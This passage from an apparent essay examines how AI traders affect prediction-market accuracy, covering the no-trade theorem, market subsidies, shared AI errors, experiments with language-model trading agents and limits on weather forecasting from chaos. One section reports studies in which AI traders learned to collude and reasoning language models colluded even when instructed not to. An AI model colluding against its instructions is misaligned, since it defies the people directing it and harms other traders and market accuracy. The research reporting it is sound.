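From her research, Anna can tell whether the situation is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. From his, Ben can tell whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. The real situation is 3. Anna knows that it is 3 or 4, so she puts the probability of a cut at two-thirds. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so he puts it at one-third, and both want to bet.

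But Ben would refuse to bet in situation 1, where he would lose 80% of the time. So if Anna had learned {1, 2} and Ben accepted, she could conclude that the situation was 2, where she would probably lose. She would therefore refuse whenever she learned {1, 2}. By the same reasoning, Ben would refuse whenever he learned {4, 5}, because Anna would never bet in situation 5.

In situation 3, then, Anna can infer from Ben's willingness to bet that the situation isn't 4, and Ben can infer from hers that it isn't 2. Both then know that it is 3, where the odds are even. Neither expects to gain, so even a slight dislike of risk will stop them from betting. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who said he wouldn't join a club that would have him as a member.

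The general theorem requires that nobody has any other motive to trade, such as insurance, and that everyone agrees on how to interpret evidence. It must also be common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Milgrom and Stokey showed that even without a single trade, the price can come to reflect everyone's information as people revise what they would pay, so prices in a market of perfect reasoners could be very accurate.

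People trade in real markets because they have other motives. A builder who will lose $10,000 if rates stay high might buy 10,000 NO contracts at 41 cents, even if they are worth only 40, because the expected loss of $100 is a cheap insurance premium. Gamblers accept a loss for the entertainment, and Kalshi's dependence on sport suggests that it has many of them. Traders may also disagree about the evidence, and two people who each trust their own AI more than the other's can keep betting against each other.

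A sponsor who wants a forecast can pay for it by subsidizing the market. The usual method is an automated market maker that follows the logarithmic market scoring rule, a pricing formula devised by Robin Hanson. It always offers to trade, and it limits what the sponsor can lose. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50 cents, the limit is *b* × ln 2, where the sponsor chooses *b*. With *b* at 1,000 contracts, that is $693. A trader who moves the price from 60 to 70 cents, and is right that the chance is 70%, earns an average of

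1,000 × [0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4)] = $21.60.

The sponsor has in effect bought the correction for $21.60, and the market needs no gamblers.

The effect of a sponsor's money depends on what it pays for. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated markets in which a sponsor divided a fixed budget between gathering news, providing liquidity and checking outcomes. Introducing perfect liquidity first improved their measure of market quality by 0.37, while introducing better information first improved it by only 0.09. Information helped much more once the other parts of the market worked, because traders need someone to trade with before they can move a price. Paying the news-gatherer for each report instead of for new evidence led it to repeat the same news, and the number of wrongly settled contracts per simulation rose from 0.80 to 2.22.

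### Whether the losing traders would leave

Without a sponsor, the money that AI traders make has to come from other traders, who might stop trading if they keep losing. If half of the noise trading in the Fed example disappeared, only two traders could recover the cost of an $8 forecast, and the price would close two-thirds of the gap instead of four-fifths, making it less accurate but still useful.

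A larger exodus could lead still more traders to leave. Vives describes a 2004 model by James Dow in which the same market can settle at either high or low liquidity. If people expect a narrow spread, they trade more, which makes it safe for market makers to keep the spread narrow. If they expect a wide spread, they trade less, and market makers have to widen it because informed traders account for more of the orders they receive.

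Competition among AIs works against this, because it reduces the noise traders' losses. People may also fail to notice that they are losing. In Project Deal, an experiment described by Chen and colleagues, AI agents bought and sold things for people. The same bike sold for $38 when Anthropic's small model Haiku was the seller and $65 when its larger model Opus was. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. People with weaker AIs could therefore take over the role gamblers play today. Kalshi's monthly volume more than doubled between August and October 2026, so there is no sign of an exodus so far.

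### Sharing the same mistake

Traders who use the same AI share its errors. If the true chance of a rate cut is 55% and 99 traders use an AI that estimates it at 70%, they will push the price from 60 cents to nearly 70. The gap between the price and their forecast closes almost instantly, but the price is now nearly 15 cents too high instead of five.

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. If 100 forecasters each have a typical error of ten percentage points and their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of one point. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is 7.1 points, slightly worse than the average of two independent forecasters. Chen and colleagues therefore propose counting agreement among copies of one agent as a single source. They also cite a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg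 and Manish Raghavan that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

A shared error creates an opportunity for someone with a different method, who could sell at 70 cents a contract worth 55. But that trader must be confident that the 99 others are wrong, and Milgrom and Stokey's argument is a reason for doubt. The trader also needs enough money to outweigh them and may have to wait months to find out who was right.

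AIs can also rely too much on the market price. Giving it a lot of weight is sensible for a single forecaster, since most AI systems do worse than the price. Suppose, though, that every AI gives the price 80% of the weight and its own research 20%. The Fed contract costs 60 cents, and each AI's research independently produces an estimate of 70%, so each AI's blended forecast is 62%. After the spread and fee, a taker on Kalshi needs a forecast above 62.67% to profit from buying, so none of them trades. The price stays at 60 cents despite all the research supporting 70%, and every AI will use that price as evidence again tomorrow.

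This example has a theoretical counterpart. In a market without trading costs, the price keeps adjusting so that a trader can always profit from acting on private information. Vives notes that when trading has a transaction cost, informed traders will almost surely all stop trading at some point, so the price never reaches the true value.

### Experiments with markets of AI agents

Prices can combine traders' separate information only if traders learn from one another's orders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Three agents each received private clues about a yes-or-no question and took turns trading with an automated market maker that used Hanson's rule. Together, the clues always revealed the answer, so if the final price had reflected all of them, the correct side would have ended at a dollar.

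Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and varied how hard the clues were to combine. In the easiest version, an agent had to reason about only one other agent's clue. The hardest was based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people use others' behavior to work out whether their own face is dirty.

| Difficulty | Median final price of the correct side |
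|---|---|
| Easy and medium | Almost $1 |
| Hard | 73 cents |
| Very hard | 50 cents |

At 50 cents, the price contains no information. The median also doesn't show that in a minority of markets, the agents became almost certain of the wrong answer. Letting the agents talk, giving them more rounds or telling them to plan ahead made no significant difference, and neither did telling new agents what had worked in earlier markets.

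In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models. The models combined the clues more often in the three easier versions but not in the hardest one, where they made fewer confident mistakes and instead left the price near 50 cents.

People have similar limits. Most human subjects manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Galanis also cites a 2021 analysis by Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth, which found that prices in 664 experimental markets with human traders reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. The AI experiments show that a group of capable AIs can have all the information it needs and still get the price wrong, but they don't show that AI agents are worse than people at learning from prices. The results may also not carry over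 to an exchange with thousands of traders, because the experiments used three agents with artificial clues and models have improved since April.

In these experiments, an agent earned more when its own model was more capable but less when the group's average capability was higher, which fits the theory of competition.

### AIs that learn not to compete

The nine traders in the first table could raise their total profit from $30 to $50 by all buying less. Each would then make $5.56 instead of $3.33. But any one of them could make $15.43 by secretly buying more while the others held back. If similar opportunities keep appearing, though, and the others respond to cheating by competing fully from then on, the cheater gives up $2.22 each time. After five rounds, the cheater has lost more than it gained.

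Trading programs can learn this kind of restraint without an agreement. Galanis summarizes simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) in which AI speculators trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, came to collude and made the market less efficient. If the nine traders colluded fully, they would behave like Kyle's single trader and close half of the gap instead of 90%, and adding more colluding AIs would not change the price.

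Language models have behaved similarly in games where they set prices for goods. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Riemer and colleagues in which models that reason before answering colluded even when instructed not to.

Collusion is harder to sustain on an open exchange, though. Anyone with the same forecast can join, buy the contracts that the colluding traders are holding back from buying, and take much of the profit. Collusion may also be less profitable than competing. *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) shows that when informed traders are very unsure how much noise trading there will be, one of them can expect to earn more by competing than the whole group would earn by colluding. The risk of collusion is probably greatest in small markets where the same few programs trade against each other every day.

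### What adoption has done to profits

The stock market provides some early evidence on whether profits from trading with AI shrink as more people use the same tools. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026), two of Chen's co-authors, found that GPT-4 could predict share returns from news about individual companies, but that its predictions became less useful as language models became more widely used. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI has made it less valuable to process some kinds of information. Competition is a natural explanation, but many other things that affect markets changed over the same period.

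Firms with better tools than their rivals can still do well in the meantime. Galanis cites research by Sheng and colleagues (2026), who found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than other funds after adjusting for risk. The better-run funds may have adopted AI first, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

Traders' profits may fall without a matching improvement in prices. Galanis also cites a 2018 study by Brian Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can discourage people from gathering information, so that prices reflect less about companies' underlying value. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's problem in practice. A program that detects informed orders and quickly copies them reduces the reward for the person who did the research. AI makes research cheaper, but it can also make such copying easier, and the accuracy of prices will depend on which effect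 is larger.

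## What chaos leaves for any forecaster to know

Research can't uncover what nobody can measure, however cheap it becomes. McShevitz made this point in the same comment as the one about arbitrage, arguing that without perfect information about a chaotic system's present state, no forecaster can predict it far ahead, however intelligent. AI forecasters may therefore reach a limit on accuracy that has little to do with intelligence. McShevitz doesn't say how near that limit is, or whether traders could still earn anything once they reached it.

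### How small errors grow

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, yet small differences in its starting state quickly become large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) adds that such a system never settles into a repeating cycle, and warns against confusing fixed rules with predictability. A forecast can fail without any randomness if the forecaster is slightly wrong about where the system started.

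One of the encyclopedia's examples repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3000 and from 0.3001 gives similar numbers at first, such as 0.088 and 0.086 after five steps, but after 12 steps the numbers are 0.55 and 0.15. The difference has grown about 4,000-fold, an average of one doubling per step.

If errors grow at a steady exponential rate, the predictability horizon (the time beyond which a forecast is useless) is

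*T* = ln(Δ/δ) / λ,

where δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ the largest error a forecaster can tolerate and λ the growth rate. Suppose that errors double every two days, so λ is ln 2 / 2, or 0.347 per day. A forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees and has no use for a forecast that is off by more than 3.2. The error can double five times before it gets that large, so the horizon is ten days.

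Measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/0.347, or about 20 days. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would need an initial error with 54 zeros after the decimal point, and no amount of intelligence can make up for less precise measurements.

By the same arithmetic, a trader whose measurements are ten times more precise than everyone else's can forecast about 6.6 days further ahead with the same accuracy. The trader's forecasts still have a horizon, but the trader can predict a given event earlier than the market can.

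*Predictability*, a technical review, calls the formula too naive for realistic systems. The formula uses a long-run average growth rate, but errors can temporarily grow faster or slower than that. It also describes tiny errors, while real ones start out large enough to behave differently. Weather forecasters account for the varying growth rate by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting points. If the runs stay close together, the weather is predictable at that time. If 30 of the 50 runs produce rain, a simple forecast would put the chance of rain at 60%.

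### A horizon that better measurement can't move

In the formula, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring better. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this isn't always possible in some systems. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains his argument with weather models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. The best global models have boxes about ten kilometers wide.

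Suppose that such a model forecasts storms accurately for seven days, and that a bigger computer allows boxes half as wide. The model now includes smaller swirls of air. But errors grow faster in small swirls than in large ones, and they spread from the small to the large. If errors at the new scale double twice as fast, the improvement buys only 3.5 more days. Halving the boxes again buys 1.75, and so on:

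7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 + … = 14 days.

The total never passes 14 days, however small the boxes become, and only a forecaster with no error at all could escape that limit. Lorenz's own calculation put the horizon at about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Lorenz's result depends on errors spreading to larger scales and doubling faster at smaller ones. Scientists disagree about how well this describes the real atmosphere. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow while stressing results for a different kind of turbulence. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the full equations of fluid motion have a finite prediction horizon. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) found evidence that the effect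 exists in the atmosphere but comes and goes, and that running many forecasts can reveal when it is present.

Other researchers doubt that the smallest errors matter most. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest errors were in the broad weather patterns. They suggest that such errors often limit regional forecasts, which would help forecasters because broad patterns are easier to measure than small swirls of air. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas because friction between air molecules wipes out such a small disturbance. They still accept that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

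### How far ahead the weather is predictable

The traditional limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is about two weeks. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) traces this limit to a computer model from the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days, though people often credit the limit to Lorenz's 1969 work. At that rate, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks, so the limit assumes a starting error about a seventh as large as the error that makes a forecast useless. Better measurement should therefore extend the limit.

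In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) tried to find out how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on decades of past weather, and started it from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state on a given day in 2020. They compared its forecast with what had happened, then worked backwards through the model to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes, ran the model again, and repeated the process many times.

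Across 732 starting times, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error at ten days. Vonich and Hakim adjusted a smaller set of 61 to fit 32 days of weather, and those forecasts were still useful at 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33. The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so a starting point that leads to a good month-long forecast seems to be consistent with today's measurements.

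Nobody could have traded on these forecasts, because making them required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Some of Vonich and Hakim's changes to the starting states may have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the same adjusted states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the squared error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the comparison probably understates how much of the improvement came from more accurate starting states.

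AI weather models may also be a poor way to measure the limit. Tiny errors grow explosively in physics-based models, as Lorenz expected, but not in AI models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast movements of the air. They tested four versions of Pangu-Weather, each with a different time step. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps, which had learned from more detailed data, behaved more like a physics-based model and gave useful forecasts for only two days.

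By this account, AI models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small swirls without learning how quickly errors in those swirls grow. In a simplified weather system where Hassanzadeh and colleagues had complete data, errors in a model trained on the coarse version grew at about an eighth of the true rate. GraphCast's month-long forecasts might therefore reflect the smoothness of its training data more than the predictability of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim respond that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. But they chose the starting states to produce that match, so how far ahead weather can be forecast is still in dispute.

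Broad averages can be predicted further ahead than daily weather. According to the European forecasting center ECMWF, its 2013 system could predict a large tropical pattern of rain and wind called the Madden–Julian Oscillation about 27 days ahead, a gain of roughly one day per year since 2004. It could predict the sea temperatures associated with El Niño months ahead. Forecasters can therefore have useful information about a contract on El Niño next summer much earlier than about a contract on rain in Chicago on a given day that summer.

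### Betting on tomorrow's temperature

A better weather model is valuable to traders on Kalshi. Trading in its weather contracts grew 500% in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion annually in August 2026, according to Gil's *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (2026).

Many of these contracts are about tomorrow's highest temperature in a city. Kalshi divides the possible temperatures into ranges and offers a contract on each. Suppose the contract on 84–85 degrees costs 20 cents, 86–87 costs 50 and 88–89 costs 30. Weighting the middle of each range by its price gives a market forecast of 86.7 degrees.

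*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) found that market forecasts of the next day's high were more accurate than the public ones. Traders can start from the published forecasts and add whatever those missed, so they don't need a better weather model than the meteorologists'. A newcomer who relies only on the public forecast is therefore betting against a more accurate one.

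Someone with a better model than the market's can still profit. Suppose traders expect a high of 86 degrees with a typical error of 2.5 degrees, so a contract on more than 88 degrees costs 21 cents. A new model predicts 87 degrees with a typical error of 2 degrees, which raises the chance to 31%. Its owner can expect to gain ten cents per contract before costs. Once everybody uses the same model, the contract will cost 31 cents and the profit will disappear, but nobody will know whether the temperature will pass 88.

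That could happen quickly, because AI weather models cost far less to run than physics-based ones, and leading forecasting centers have begun to use them. Other traders also have good forecasts, which limits profit from these contracts. Chaos has little to do with that limit, because every estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted extends well beyond tomorrow.

Chaos matters more for the newest contracts. CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Kalshi began taking requests for weather contracts on places no bigger than one square kilometer. If Lorenz's estimates are roughly right, a forecaster might know five days ahead that a region will have showers but not which square kilometer they will hit. A better model would then have no advantage over one that used only the regional odds. It could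 gain an advantage in the last hour or so, when radar can track individual clouds.

### Whether human affairs leave room for better forecasts

Nobody has measured an error-doubling time for elections or wars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to identify the mechanisms of chaos from only a series of observations, such as the hourly price of hog futures. Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts. A trusted forecast of an easy victory might keep some of the favorite's supporters at home. Researchers therefore look for the limit of predictability indirectly, by checking how much sophisticated forecasts improve on simple ones.

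*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that prediction markets improve surprisingly little on simple models. One such model for American football started with the home team's average chance of winning, 58%, and added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning percentages. It used no other information, such as injuries or weather. If the home team had won 62.5% of its last 16 games and the visitors 37.5%, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance.

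When predicting the final difference in points, the Las Vegas betting market had a root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 13.3 points, and the simple model's error was 0.4 points higher, or 3%. In nearly 20,000 baseball games, the market and a similar model both had an error of 0.49 in the predicted chance of winning, by the same measure.

Goel and colleagues built a model that predicted films' opening-weekend takings from the number of screens and web searches. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, did 6% better across 97 films. The researchers used a logarithmic scale because takings range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions. On that scale, the market was typically wrong by a factor of 1.9 and the model by a factor of 2.0.

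They concluded that extra information soon stops helping much, and that prediction may have "rather severe limits". Daniel Reeves, one of the four researchers, has since used the study to argue that AI may have little left to gain. If a market of motivated people can barely beat a formula with three numbers, perhaps most of what remains is chance.

Astral Codex Ten replied in August 2026 with *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, which describes two scenarios. In the first, the best human forecasters are already close to the limit, so AI forecasters level off at or slightly above human performance. In the second, AI forecasters keep improving until they are far better than any person. The post gives the second scenario about a 70% chance.

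One reason is that whether 3% is small depends on the comparison. A forecaster who always backed the home team, without knowing who was playing, had an error of 14.5 points. Knowing the teams and their records reduced that error by about 0.8 points, and the market's extra knowledge reduced it by another 0.4, about half as much.

Sport is also unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. If the winner were obvious, few people would watch. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated their analysis for games between a winning team and a losing one, but the market's lead was still small. Astral Codex Ten still objects that forecasters do much better in geopolitics. Compared with always answering 50%, the market improved the Brier score for football by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improved theirs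 by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

That comparison shows that geopolitical questions are easier to forecast than football matches, but not that human forecasters have left more room for improvement on them. "Will the US bomb Canada next month?" has an obvious answer, so everyone scores well and an AI can hardly do better. The author's example of a question with a lot of room is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be able to answer it with near certainty, which no amount of understanding would allow for a football match.

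The post then estimates how large the improvement could be. On its scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. It assumes that the step from the best people to the best possible AI will resemble an earlier step, and considers how such an AI would value a 50-cent contract that is in fact going to pay.

| Earlier step | Score of the best possible AI | Its average probability for the true outcome |
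|---|---|---|
| From simple statistics to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional superforecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to chess computers | 85 | 62% |

The author calls these figures guesses, and some of the calculations relied on AI. The figures also depend on the next step being about as large as an earlier one, which is disputed. One piece of evidence suggests otherwise. The author asked Claude Code to repeat the sports comparison with current prices from Kalshi and Polymarket, and it reported almost the same small advantage as in 2010, despite far more trading. The author could not follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

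A trader could make a great deal of money from a gain of four percentage points. Suppose that half of a large set of 50-cent contracts have a 64% chance of paying, the other half have a 36% chance, and only one AI can tell them apart. The AI gives the true outcome a probability of 64% in about 64% of cases and 36% in the rest, for an average of about 54%. It can also expect to make 14 cents on every contract before costs. With an average of 62%, it could expect to make about 24 cents.

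Goel and colleagues also conceded that small differences in accuracy may add up to large gains in betting markets. Even if they are right that most of the remaining error is chance, the first trader with a better forecast might still make a large profit.

### A fair price for an uncertain event

Part of the difference between a price and the final outcome comes from randomness that nobody can remove. Part comes from information that somebody could find today but that the price leaves out. The rest comes from information that doesn't exist yet but will arrive before the contract resolves.

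Suppose that the best attainable probability of rain on Saturday is 60%, meaning that no forecaster could do better with any measurement available today. Write *q* for that probability and *p* for the price. The price's expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the uncertainty that nobody can remove today, and the second is the mispricing, which is the only part a trader can profit from.

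| Best attainable probability | Price | Uncertainty | Mispricing | Expected profit per contract before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 cents | 0.2400 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 cents | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 10 cents |
| 98% | 98 cents | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 90 cents | 0.0196 | 0.0064 | 8 cents |

Chaos limits how accurate a weather forecast can be, but a trader's profit depends on how far the price is from the best possible forecast. If that forecast gives an event a 60% chance, the outcome is nearly as uncertain as possible, and even a trader who has the forecast has no reason to trade the contract at 60 cents. At 50 cents, the same trader expects to gain ten cents, although the weather is no more predictable. The mispricing accounts for only 4% of the price's expected score, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy could easily miss it. A contract on an event that is 98% certain can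 also be profitable if it is mispriced.

In practice, nobody knows *q*. Even a well-calibrated market may lack information that would separate its 60-cent contracts into those more likely and those less likely to pay out. Only a forecaster who manages to separate them can show that the market had not reached the limit of what can be predicted.

Profits seem to depend more on how much attention a market gets than on how uncertain the event is. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* tested whether traders could have made money on Kalshi in 2024 by following poll-based forecasts. No model made a profit in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. One model clearly did in individual House races, where the contracts were six days old and had drawn less than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's elections. Those races were not obviously more predictable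 than the presidential ones. The evidence is thin because there were only 24 House races, but it fits the idea that traders had not yet corrected the prices.

### Why gaps keep reopening

Suppose the rain contract costs 60 cents on Monday, and 60% is the best attainable probability. On Tuesday, a weather balloon measures more moisture than expected, and the best probability rises to 68%. Monday's price was right, but it is now eight cents too low, though nobody made a mistake. Whoever first sees the new measurement, or first works out what it implies, can profit until the price reaches 68 cents.

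We can calculate how much news of this kind to expect. If a price always equals the best attainable probability, its changes are unpredictable, and their squares add up to an average of *q*(1 − *q*) by the time the contract resolves, where *q* is the starting price in dollars. For a 60-cent contract, that is 0.24. If the news is spread evenly over 60 days, the price typically moves by √(0.24/60), or 6.3 cents a day. An efficient price for an uncertain event therefore has to keep moving, and somebody can trade before each move is complete.

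This supports the second commenter, who said that new information would keep opening gaps for machines to close. Chaos adds to that information, because a disturbance too small for anyone to measure on Monday may be a visible storm by Thursday.

But with better forecasting, prices reflect some of this news before it arrives. Suppose a new model can identify which 60-cent rain contracts have a 90% chance of paying (60% of them) and which have a 15% chance (the other 40%). Its owner can profit immediately by buying the first group and selling the second. When everyone has the model, prices will start at 90 or 15 cents, and the average uncertainty left for later news to resolve, measured as variance, will be 0.105 instead of 0.24. Traders who make money by reacting to news would then have less to react to.

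How early traders can anticipate the weather depends on how far ahead it can be predicted. If Vonich and Hakim are right and somebody learns to find their starting states in real time, weather traders could know on the first of the month some of what they now learn in the third week. No model can predict the weather beyond that limit, so prices will keep changing as news arrives.
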